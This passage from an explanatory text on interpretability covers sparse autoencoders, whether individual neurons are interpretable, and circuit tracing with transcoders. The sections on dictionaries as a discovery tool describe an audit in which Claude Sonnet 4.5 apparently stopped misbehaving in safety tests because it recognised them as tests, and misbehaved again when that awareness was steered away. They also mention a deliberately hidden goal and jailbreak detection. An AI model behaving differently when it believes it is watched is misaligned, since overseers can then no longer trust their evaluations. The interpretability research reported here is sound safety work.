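The result shows that a layer can represent an enormous number of linear features, but not that trained models use this capacity. The next layer also couldn't read all the features separately, because each of its neurons takes only one reading.

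### Training a dictionary

Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition by training them so that very few neurons were active at once, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with an example in which a single neuron is either on or off and there are four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts the token after A with certainty and divides its probability equally among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always divides its probability equally between two tokens, for an average loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training favours the neuron that responds to both because the loss is lower.

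They therefore left the model as it was and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to take its activations apart. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has dimensions, and works in three steps:

1. The encoder calculates a strength for each dictionary entry. It subtracts an offset b from the activation h, takes the dot product with the entry's reading vector e, adds a constant c and applies a ReLU: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ).
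2. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the entries' directions d in proportion to their strengths: ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
3. Training adjusts all these vectors and constants to make the loss ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) as small as possible, averaged over a very large number of activations.

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many entries at once. For example, suppose a dictionary contains the three directions from the plane, with the same vectors for reading and writing, no offsets and λ = 0.1. When only A is active, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is just the penalty, 0.1. When A and B are both active, the dictionary gives each a strength of 0.5, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be and the loss is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35.

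The penalty also shrinks the strengths slightly. For a lone feature of strength 1, the loss is lowest if the autoencoder gives it a strength of 0.95. Some newer designs drop the penalty and instead keep only the k largest strengths, a rule known as TopK.

No one specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should learn. A person or another language model labels each dictionary entry afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

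### From Arabic script to the Golden Gate Bridge

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations and concentrated on one with 4,096. One of its entries responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When they set the entry to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone studying only neurons would have missed the feature. They also trained a dictionary on a second model that had a different random start, and the activity of one of its entries had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic entry.

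In May 2024, Anthropic researchers reported finding millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main products. The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. For a day, Anthropic let the public talk to the altered model. Within weeks, OpenAI's *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* (2024) announced a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4.

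These experiments establish that some entries have clear meanings and matching effects on the output, but not that the dictionary as a whole divides the model's activity the way the model itself does. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the match between their two models as a sign that features are more than an artefact of one network.

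### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers can test a dictionary by replacing an activation with its reconstruction and running the rest of the model. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) treats the result as a proxy model, whose predictions researchers can compare with those of the original. OpenAI found that with its dictionary in place, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. Researchers often report the share of performance recovered compared with replacing the activations with zeros. This measure makes dictionaries look better, because zeros damage a model so badly that a dictionary scoring 90% can still make the model much worse.

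The error shrinks as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, fitted a scaling law relating the error to the number of entries and the number active at once. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that performance on practical tasks often levels off or falls as dictionaries get larger.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has defended dictionaries against the objection that they are incomplete. He doubts that an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model would be much more valuable than an approximate one, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, the vague kind should be useful already. This is a reasonable answer when a dictionary finds a feature, but it helps less when the dictionary finds nothing, because the missing feature may be in the part of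 the activation that the reconstruction leaves out.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary trained on the same activations often has several narrow entries in place of a broad one, which is called feature splitting. An entry for mathematics might split into entries for algebra, geometry and statistics, and the method gives no way to tell which dictionary has the right level of detail. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares dictionaries for GPT-2 ranging from 768 entries to nearly 100,000. Leask and colleagues (2025) later concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find "canonical units of analysis". They found that entries in large dictionaries often break down into simpler ones, such as an "Einstein" entry that breaks down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that even dictionaries trained on the same data can learn different features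 if they start from different random numbers.

A defender can reply that dictionaries of different sizes can all be accurate, as maps at different scales can. Marks is content to regard sparse autoencoders as a kind of "fancy clustering" with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms, and the clusters an algorithm finds also depend on how many it is set to find. Someone who defends the method this way keeps it as a tool but gives up the claim that the dictionary's entries are the model's basic units.

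Absorption is a more awkward problem, because an entry can seem to have a simple meaning yet fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. On the word "snake", a dictionary with a separate entry for each feature needs a total strength of 2 to reconstruct the activation. If the "snake" entry instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the loss, so training pushes the "snake" entry to absorb the other feature. The "starts with S" entry then does not activate on "snake", even though the model has represented the word's first letter.

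The Arabic-script entry had a gap that looks similar. In the examples Bricken and colleagues checked, it failed to respond to the prefix "al-" five times, and a different Arabic-script entry was active in exactly those places. Such a gap is harmless in a study of alphabets but would matter if someone relied on a single entry to detect deception.

The main remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls. It requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations by itself, which makes a general entry less likely to miss cases that later, more specific entries cover. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who are otherwise pessimistic about dictionaries, thought this fairly small change had made substantial progress on the problem.

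### Interpretable entries from random networks

Researchers usually judge a dictionary partly by how easy its entries are to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether being easy to describe is evidence that an entry reflects something the model has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on the open Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with the trained weights replaced by random numbers. To score each entry, one language model described it from example texts, and a model then used the description to judge which tokens in other examples would activate the entry.

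The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. The gap was wider in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model. The scores may overlap because the text itself supplies the structure. Most words are rare, and a random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so a dictionary can learn an entry for it. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell nearly to chance.

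The entries themselves differed, however. In the trained models, entries from later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they stood for more abstract features. In the random models, entries at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. The result therefore casts serious doubt on the score, but much less on an entry supported by other evidence. A random network predicts text so badly that no ablation could reveal a useful role like that of the Arabic-script entry.

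In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the dictionary instead of the model. Using activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, they compared fully trained autoencoders with ones that had some parts fixed at random values. In one version, the directions of the dictionary entries had to stay close to random starting points. Its entries scored 0.88 on average for ease of description, against 0.90 with full training, and it explained 0.79 of the variation in the activations, against 0.85. It did as well or better on a test of editing one fact about a subject, such as a city, without changing the others.

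The "close to random" restriction still allowed each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to give it a component 0.6 of its length along a new, useful direction learned in training. When the directions could not move at all, the explained variation fell to 0.58 and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Accuracy at recognising concepts such as sentiment from a single entry was still 0.70, the same as for a trained dictionary. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

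The same researchers also made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by combining about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200. This let them check whether autoencoders find the true features, which nobody can do in a real model. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

| Design | True features found, all equally common | True features found, some much rarer |
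|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the more realistic setting on the right, all four explained about 71% of the variation, so a fairly good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are correct. The features they found were nearly all among the most common.

This test is harsh in how tightly it packs the features. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, and with 20 features active the errors add up to roughly 0.45 on any one reading. This makes the features hard for any linear reader to separate, including the autoencoder's encoder, and real models may leave more space between theirs. TopK's success in the easier setting still means that the information could be recovered there. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a rejection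 of the approach.

### Dictionaries against simple probes

An imperfect dictionary could still help with practical problems. Smith and colleagues chose a task on which they expected a dictionary to do well, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and the final test used jailbreaks that were new to the detector. They reasoned that a detector based on a few meaningful dictionary entries would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than a probe that uses the whole activation.

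Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better, separating harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly even on the new data (0.999, where 1 is perfect). The best single dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the dictionary had discarded some of the relevant information.

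Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found no consistent advantage over simple baselines, although dictionaries occasionally outperformed them on individual datasets. Smith and colleagues cite similarly disappointing results from steering and from making models forget things. They decided to prioritize research on sparse autoencoders less and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

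Marks objected to the inference from the probing result. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better, because the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, and that could be false however good the dictionary is. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a large gap still suggests a failure to find the right concepts, and that the decision rested on many results together.

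Another participant in the same discussion suggested that the model's own concept might be "schmarmful" intent, which is close to what people mean by harmful intent but not identical. A good dictionary would find this concept, whereas a probe trained on human labels would find the human one. Researchers could test this by checking which of the two better predicts what the model does next, such as whether it refuses. The probing experiments did not make this comparison, though it is the more relevant one for learning what a model thinks.

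Dictionaries did unexpectedly help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. An entry that seemed to respond to question marks separated harmful from harmless requests well, which led them to notice that only the harmless examples included questions. They corrected the data, which probably improved the linear probe that beat the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can also catch such mistakes.

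### Dictionaries as a tool for discovery

By the end of 2025, the two sides disagreed less than they appeared to. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December by Google DeepMind's team, calls sparse autoencoders a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, which means finding things nobody has thought to look for. Its examples include a representation of whether a model knows facts about a given person or thing, and a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends building a dataset for it and using simpler methods.

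An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the second case. The model had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's safety tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, it misbehaved again about 8% of the time. According to the DeepMind team, directions from sparse autoencoders did no better here than ordinary steering vectors.

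Researchers continued to work on dictionaries in 2026 and paid more attention to checking them. Korznikov and colleagues propose that any new design should first beat their partly random versions by a clear margin. Researchers also use transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, to trace how features affect one another. In the discussion with Marks, one of the DeepMind researchers welcomed that work, partly because the people doing it accept some correction of the dictionary by hand and no longer assume that its entries are the model's "true basis".

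## Neurons as the units of description

An MLP block is already divided into separate units, its neurons. Studying them requires no second network and leaves no reconstruction error, so a learned dictionary is worth training only if people can't interpret the neurons themselves. For several years, most interpretability researchers thought neurons were uninterpretable, but in late 2026 several groups argued that this view was largely mistaken.

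### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The most famous evidence came from a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata studied the neurons in that network's last layer with Chris Olah, and recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, that almost none of them were easy to interpret.

Neurons in language models also seemed hard to interpret. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues graded the neurons of their one-layer model on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used language models to explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most lenient measure.

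The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition, which had seemed to explain these results. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are at right angles, so the layer can represent both features without superposition. Each neuron still responds to both features, because neither direction lines up with a single neuron.

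Researchers moved on to learned dictionaries anyway. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from October 2026, still describes a consensus in the field that interpreting a model requires moving beyond the neuron as a unit.

### What a gated neuron reads and writes

Most of the models in the recent studies use gated neurons, of a type called SwiGLU, which are slightly more complicated than the neurons in GPT-2. Each has two reading vectors, g and u, and one output vector, w. If x is the rescaled vector from the residual stream, the neuron's activation is

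a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and the neuron adds a × w to the stream. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and never goes below about −0.28. The first factor therefore works as a gate. If g·x is 3, the gate has the value 2.86, and the activation is 5.7 when u·x is 2 and −5.7 when u·x is −2. If g·x is −3, the gate is nearly shut at −0.14, and the same two values of u·x give activations of only −0.28 and 0.28.

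A gated neuron can thus fire strongly in either direction, and researchers call the two signs its poles. The neuron adds w to the stream at the positive pole and subtracts it at the negative pole. Quite different texts can activate the two poles, so researchers often describe them separately.

What makes a neuron fire can also differ from what it writes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It promotes the word "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and also when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John at all. Judged by the texts that activate it, this is a polysemantic neuron, but its output has an obvious single meaning. (Its gate opens only for negative activations,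 so it promotes "John" by subtracting w.)

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with dictionary entries as parts of an explanation. They used sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which Llama 3.1 8B has to prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the model's neurons by their estimated effect on the gap between the two logits, kept the top-ranked ones and fixed all the others at their average activation. If m is the size of the gap, then

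faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with the full model − m with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its average. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with no neurons and 3.8 with the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they fixed only the circuit's neurons and checked whether the preference disappeared. A circuit fails this test if the model has a spare copy of the information elsewhere.

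About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the same model required about the same number of entries.

Two changes of method explain the different result. One was to use the neurons' activations. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which require circuits about 100 times larger. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages individual neurons to take on specific functions during training. The output is a sum over all the neurons, so its individual coordinates aren't favored in this way. Some of the evidence against neurons therefore came from experiments that used output coordinates instead of activations.

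Arora and colleagues also changed the method for estimating a neuron's effect. They multiply the change in its activation between the singular and plural sentences by the slope of the logit gap, which they calculate with the model's nonlinear steps held fixed. This takes one backward pass through the network, while the standard method took ten in their set-up and gave noisier results.

They then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The method picked out 257 neurons. They manually chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. By varying the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron, they could make the state replace its capital as the top answer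 on most of 50 similar questions.

The steering results are good evidence that the groups have roughly the right roles, but the names make the circuit look tidier than it is. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron whose description is mainly about Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. The six groups also leave out 234 neurons, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the verb task, preserving over 80% of the behaviour required about 100,000 connections between neurons.

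### One main job

Cammarata makes the broader claim that most individual neurons in modern language models are understandable. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire estimate that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, often with a few minor offshoots. About 7% do two related things, and the researchers can't yet explain the other 2–4%. They report similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

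Part of the jump from 1.7% to 90% comes from a change in what is counted. The 2023 figure was for whole neurons in an older model, studied with cruder tools. The new estimate counts each of a neuron's two poles separately, so a neuron whose poles each have one job would count as two successes, even though those jobs may be unrelated.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, since "diy" contains "iy" and "do it yourself" means the same as "diy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think the model had grouped unrelated things at random.

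Researchers can test recursive generalization against superposition. If a network combines features only because they rarely interfere, a neuron's new inputs should usually be unrelated to its old ones, whereas under recursive generalization they should be related. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and found that the neurons that had been hardest to interpret had begun responding to sensible, closely related inputs.

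Cammarata also changed InceptionV1's architecture, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Versions spanning a 300-fold range in size were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had less specific neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network has a neuron for each kind. The interpretability of the smaller versions is hard to reconcile with superposition, which should get worse when a network has fewer neurons.

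*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that allows only a few neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Its neurons are highly monosemantic, unlike those in the sparse networks that Bricken and colleagues had trained, so the model gives experiments a known starting point. One experiment traces how compression produces polysemantic neurons, so a shortage of space seems to contribute to polysemanticity, at least in this case.

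Mixtures are hard to use even if recursive generalization correctly explains how they arise. The resulting neuron writes the same vector for "iy" and for "do it yourself", so both an observer and the later layers need information from other neurons to distinguish the two.

According to the news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The essay got a mixed reception. The article reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal workings. Someone can know what most parts of a machine respond to and still have very little idea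 how it works, so this doesn't directly contradict the 90% estimate. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

### Predicting when a neuron fires

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss were 2, it would rise by 0.058, and the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token would fall by about 6%.

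They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron's strong activations and which later neurons use its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. Their examples include a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*NeuronScope* (2026), published ten months earlier, also splits a neuron's activations into groups and describes each one, but presents this as a way to deal with widespread polysemanticity. The disagreement is partly about how to form the groups. *NeuronScope* sorts the activating texts by meaning, whereas Tigges and colleagues sort them by the neuron's role in the computation. Sorting by meaning would give the "John" neuron at least two groups, while sorting by role might give it only one.

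Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
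- Using the description, a model wrote texts that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. Anyone who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can tell a passage about Denver from a recipe. Predicting whether the neuron also fires on a passage about Utah would be harder. The other two tests are more demanding. The third is probably the most convincing, because a description that only fitted the examples it came from would be unlikely to help anyone write new texts that activate the neuron more strongly than all of those examples.

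### What neurons contribute

Shone and Dunlap focus on neurons' outputs. They interpret a neuron's output vector with the J-lens, which matches vectors to the words they make a model more likely to say. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

The result concerns how many concepts a neuron contributes at once, so it is compatible with a good deal of polysemanticity in the older sense, in which a neuron responds to unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron fires on unrelated subjects but contributes one concept each time. A neuron that adds w for one purpose and subtracts it for another also contributes only one concept at a time. The result also provides little evidence about any output that doesn't correspond to words.

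Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network, which makes neurons in different layers easier to compare. Earlier work, such as the tuned lens paper, had suggested that representations change a lot from one layer to the next.

Facts are still spread across many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, although the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. Suppose that twenty neurons each add 0.5 to the logit for "Austin", which is 4 ahead of the next answer. Removing any seven of them, or any one, leaves the answer unchanged. Each neuron could have a clear meaning, such as Texas or state capitals, without any one of them storing the fact. A statement like "the model is recalling that Austin is the capital of Texas" would then describe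 a group of neurons, and an experiment that removed them one at a time would not reveal the group's role.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether single neurons are useful for safety work. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they output, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Trained classifiers may do better because they can combine information spread over many neurons. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

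### How far the figures depend on the measure

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages, and to steam engines and other technology of the time. A strict rater who counted these weak activations might say that the neuron has three jobs, while Cammarata would say that it has one job with offshoots. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from fairly small samples that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures.

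Researchers can define a "strong" activation in different ways. If a neuron's highest activation is 10, one researcher might count everything above 5, which could be only a handful of tokens in a million. Another might count the top 3% of activations, which is always 30,000 tokens in a million, most of them perhaps quite weak. The second definition will probably make the same neuron seem to respond to a wider mix of things.

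Automatic tools can make the opposite mistake and split one function into several. One tool listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text, so its description left out that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed have little effect on average, but an average over ordinary text can hide large effects in unusual cases. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what texts the Goodfire results are based on, and suggests trying the methods on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These requests are reasonable, because unexpected behaviour is a large part of why people want to look inside models.

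The most detailed criticism so far concerns scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep on each token to prevent their loss from rising more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grows much faster than the share falls, so the number needed per token still rises.

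| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's 7.8% also excludes one always-on expert, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share of active neurons that were kept rose to about 18%, or 12% with a more efficient way of choosing them.

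In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the result may not hold there.

These results weaken the claim that neurons are sparse, but they don't show that individual neurons are hard to understand, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could still have only one function. They also don't conflict with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, which account only for the choice between two verb forms, not the whole prediction. inneratom-ai has asked Goodfire's researchers for their objections and plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate directly.

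### Neurons and directions

Even if neurons are good units, researchers still need to talk about directions, because a neuron is itself defined by them. It reads the residual stream along the directions g and u and writes along w. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the output vectors of one layer's neurons can't all be at right angles. They form an overcomplete dictionary, much like that of a sparse autoencoder, except that this one is learned as part of the model and used in its computation.

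Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, currently expects models near full capacity to have something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. If correct, this view would explain how neurons can be legible despite the evidence that the residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions.

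The studies of 2026 therefore give good reason to prefer neurons to a learned dictionary as a first way of describing what an MLP does, at least for strong activations. But neurons don't replace directions as a description of the residual stream, which the MLP reads and adds to. Attention heads also write to the residual stream, and they have no neurons. A list of active neurons also doesn't immediately reveal a shape such as Mistral 7B's circle of weekdays. A researcher would have to add up the contributions of all the neurons and heads involved to find where "very late on Monday" falls on the circle, and the result would again be a vector in the residual stream.

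## Circuits: features joined by cause and effect

A circuit is a set of features, or other components of a model, together with the causal connections through which they carry out a computation. A list of active features omits these connections. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" while features for Dallas, Texas, capitals and Austin are all active. The model may have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. Or it may have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", with the Texas feature active only because texts about Dallas often mention Texas. The same features are active in both cases, but the Texas feature helps produce the answer only in the first, so changing it should affect the answer only in that case.

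Arora and colleagues traced this question through individual neurons in an open model, but the best-known study of it used learned features. In March 2025 Anthropic published two companion papers on tracing circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described how to draw attribution graphs, diagrams showing how much each feature contributed to other features and to the output on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

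### A stand-in for the MLP layers

The MLP is the main obstacle to drawing the connections between features. A sparse autoencoder can list the features before and after an MLP, but the MLP's nonlinear step mixes everything it receives, so the contribution of one earlier feature to one later feature has no obvious value. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It learns to predict the MLP's output vector from its input vector, using only a few active features from a large dictionary.

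Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If x₃ is the residual stream at layer 3, the features of that layer have the activations

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

where the rows of the matrix E₃ are the features' reading vectors. JumpReLU is a function that leaves numbers above a threshold unchanged and turns the rest into zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer 3 adds up what the features of the first three layers write there:

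ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

As with a sparse autoencoder, training minimises the error of this estimate plus a sparsity penalty, but here the error is summed over all layers. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. For a small 18-layer model that the researchers used to develop the method, the largest has 10 million features, of which 88 are active.

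### From one prompt to a graph

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only 50% of the time. The test was fairly hard, since it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, we can't rely on a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of such tokens to explain a particular answer.

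The researchers therefore adapt the replacement model to each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns (the weight each head gives to each position) and the factors used in the rescaling steps, and hold these fixed. At every layer and position they also add an error term, the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate. The adapted model then has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by the way the adapted model is built, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

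With attention and rescaling fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. Everything between one feature and the next is linear, and the strength of a connection, or edge, is a simple product:

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

The weight of an edge measures how well the vectors the source writes line up with the vector the target reads. It includes every linear route from source to target, such as one where an attention head carries the source's output to another position. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its total input.

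Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so the edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A "say a capital" feature contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, another feature contributes −0.6, and error terms contribute 0.4, for a total of 3.0. If the threshold is 1.5, "say Austin" is active at 3.0. Without "Texas", its input would be 1.0, which is below the threshold, so it would switch off even though "Texas" supplied only two thirds of its input. An edge measures how much a source contributed to an activation, and removing the source can change the activation by more or less than that amount.

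A full graph contains the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. For this purpose the researchers ignore the signs of the edges and scale the inputs of each feature so that they add up to one. They then multiply the shares along each path. If 60% of the input to "say Austin" comes from "Texas", and 70% of the input to "Texas" comes from "Dallas", the path through Texas gives "Dallas" an influence of 0.42 on "say Austin". If the matrix A contains all the one-step shares, the influence over paths of every length is

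B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Keeping only the features and edges with the most influence on the output typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained.

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group nodes with similar roles by hand into "supernodes". In a graph about forming an acronym, for example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but they can be grouped because all that matters there is that the word starts with D.

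The graph is a set of hypotheses about the original model, which the researchers test by intervening on the model. They usually set a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation and observe how later features and the output change. Some of the agreement between the graph and the results is automatic. The intervention holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider the effects on the model's output the most important evidence.

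### From Dallas to Austin

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph for Haiku contains the two steps a person would expect. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together activate "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also find "shortcut" reasoning alongside these two steps.

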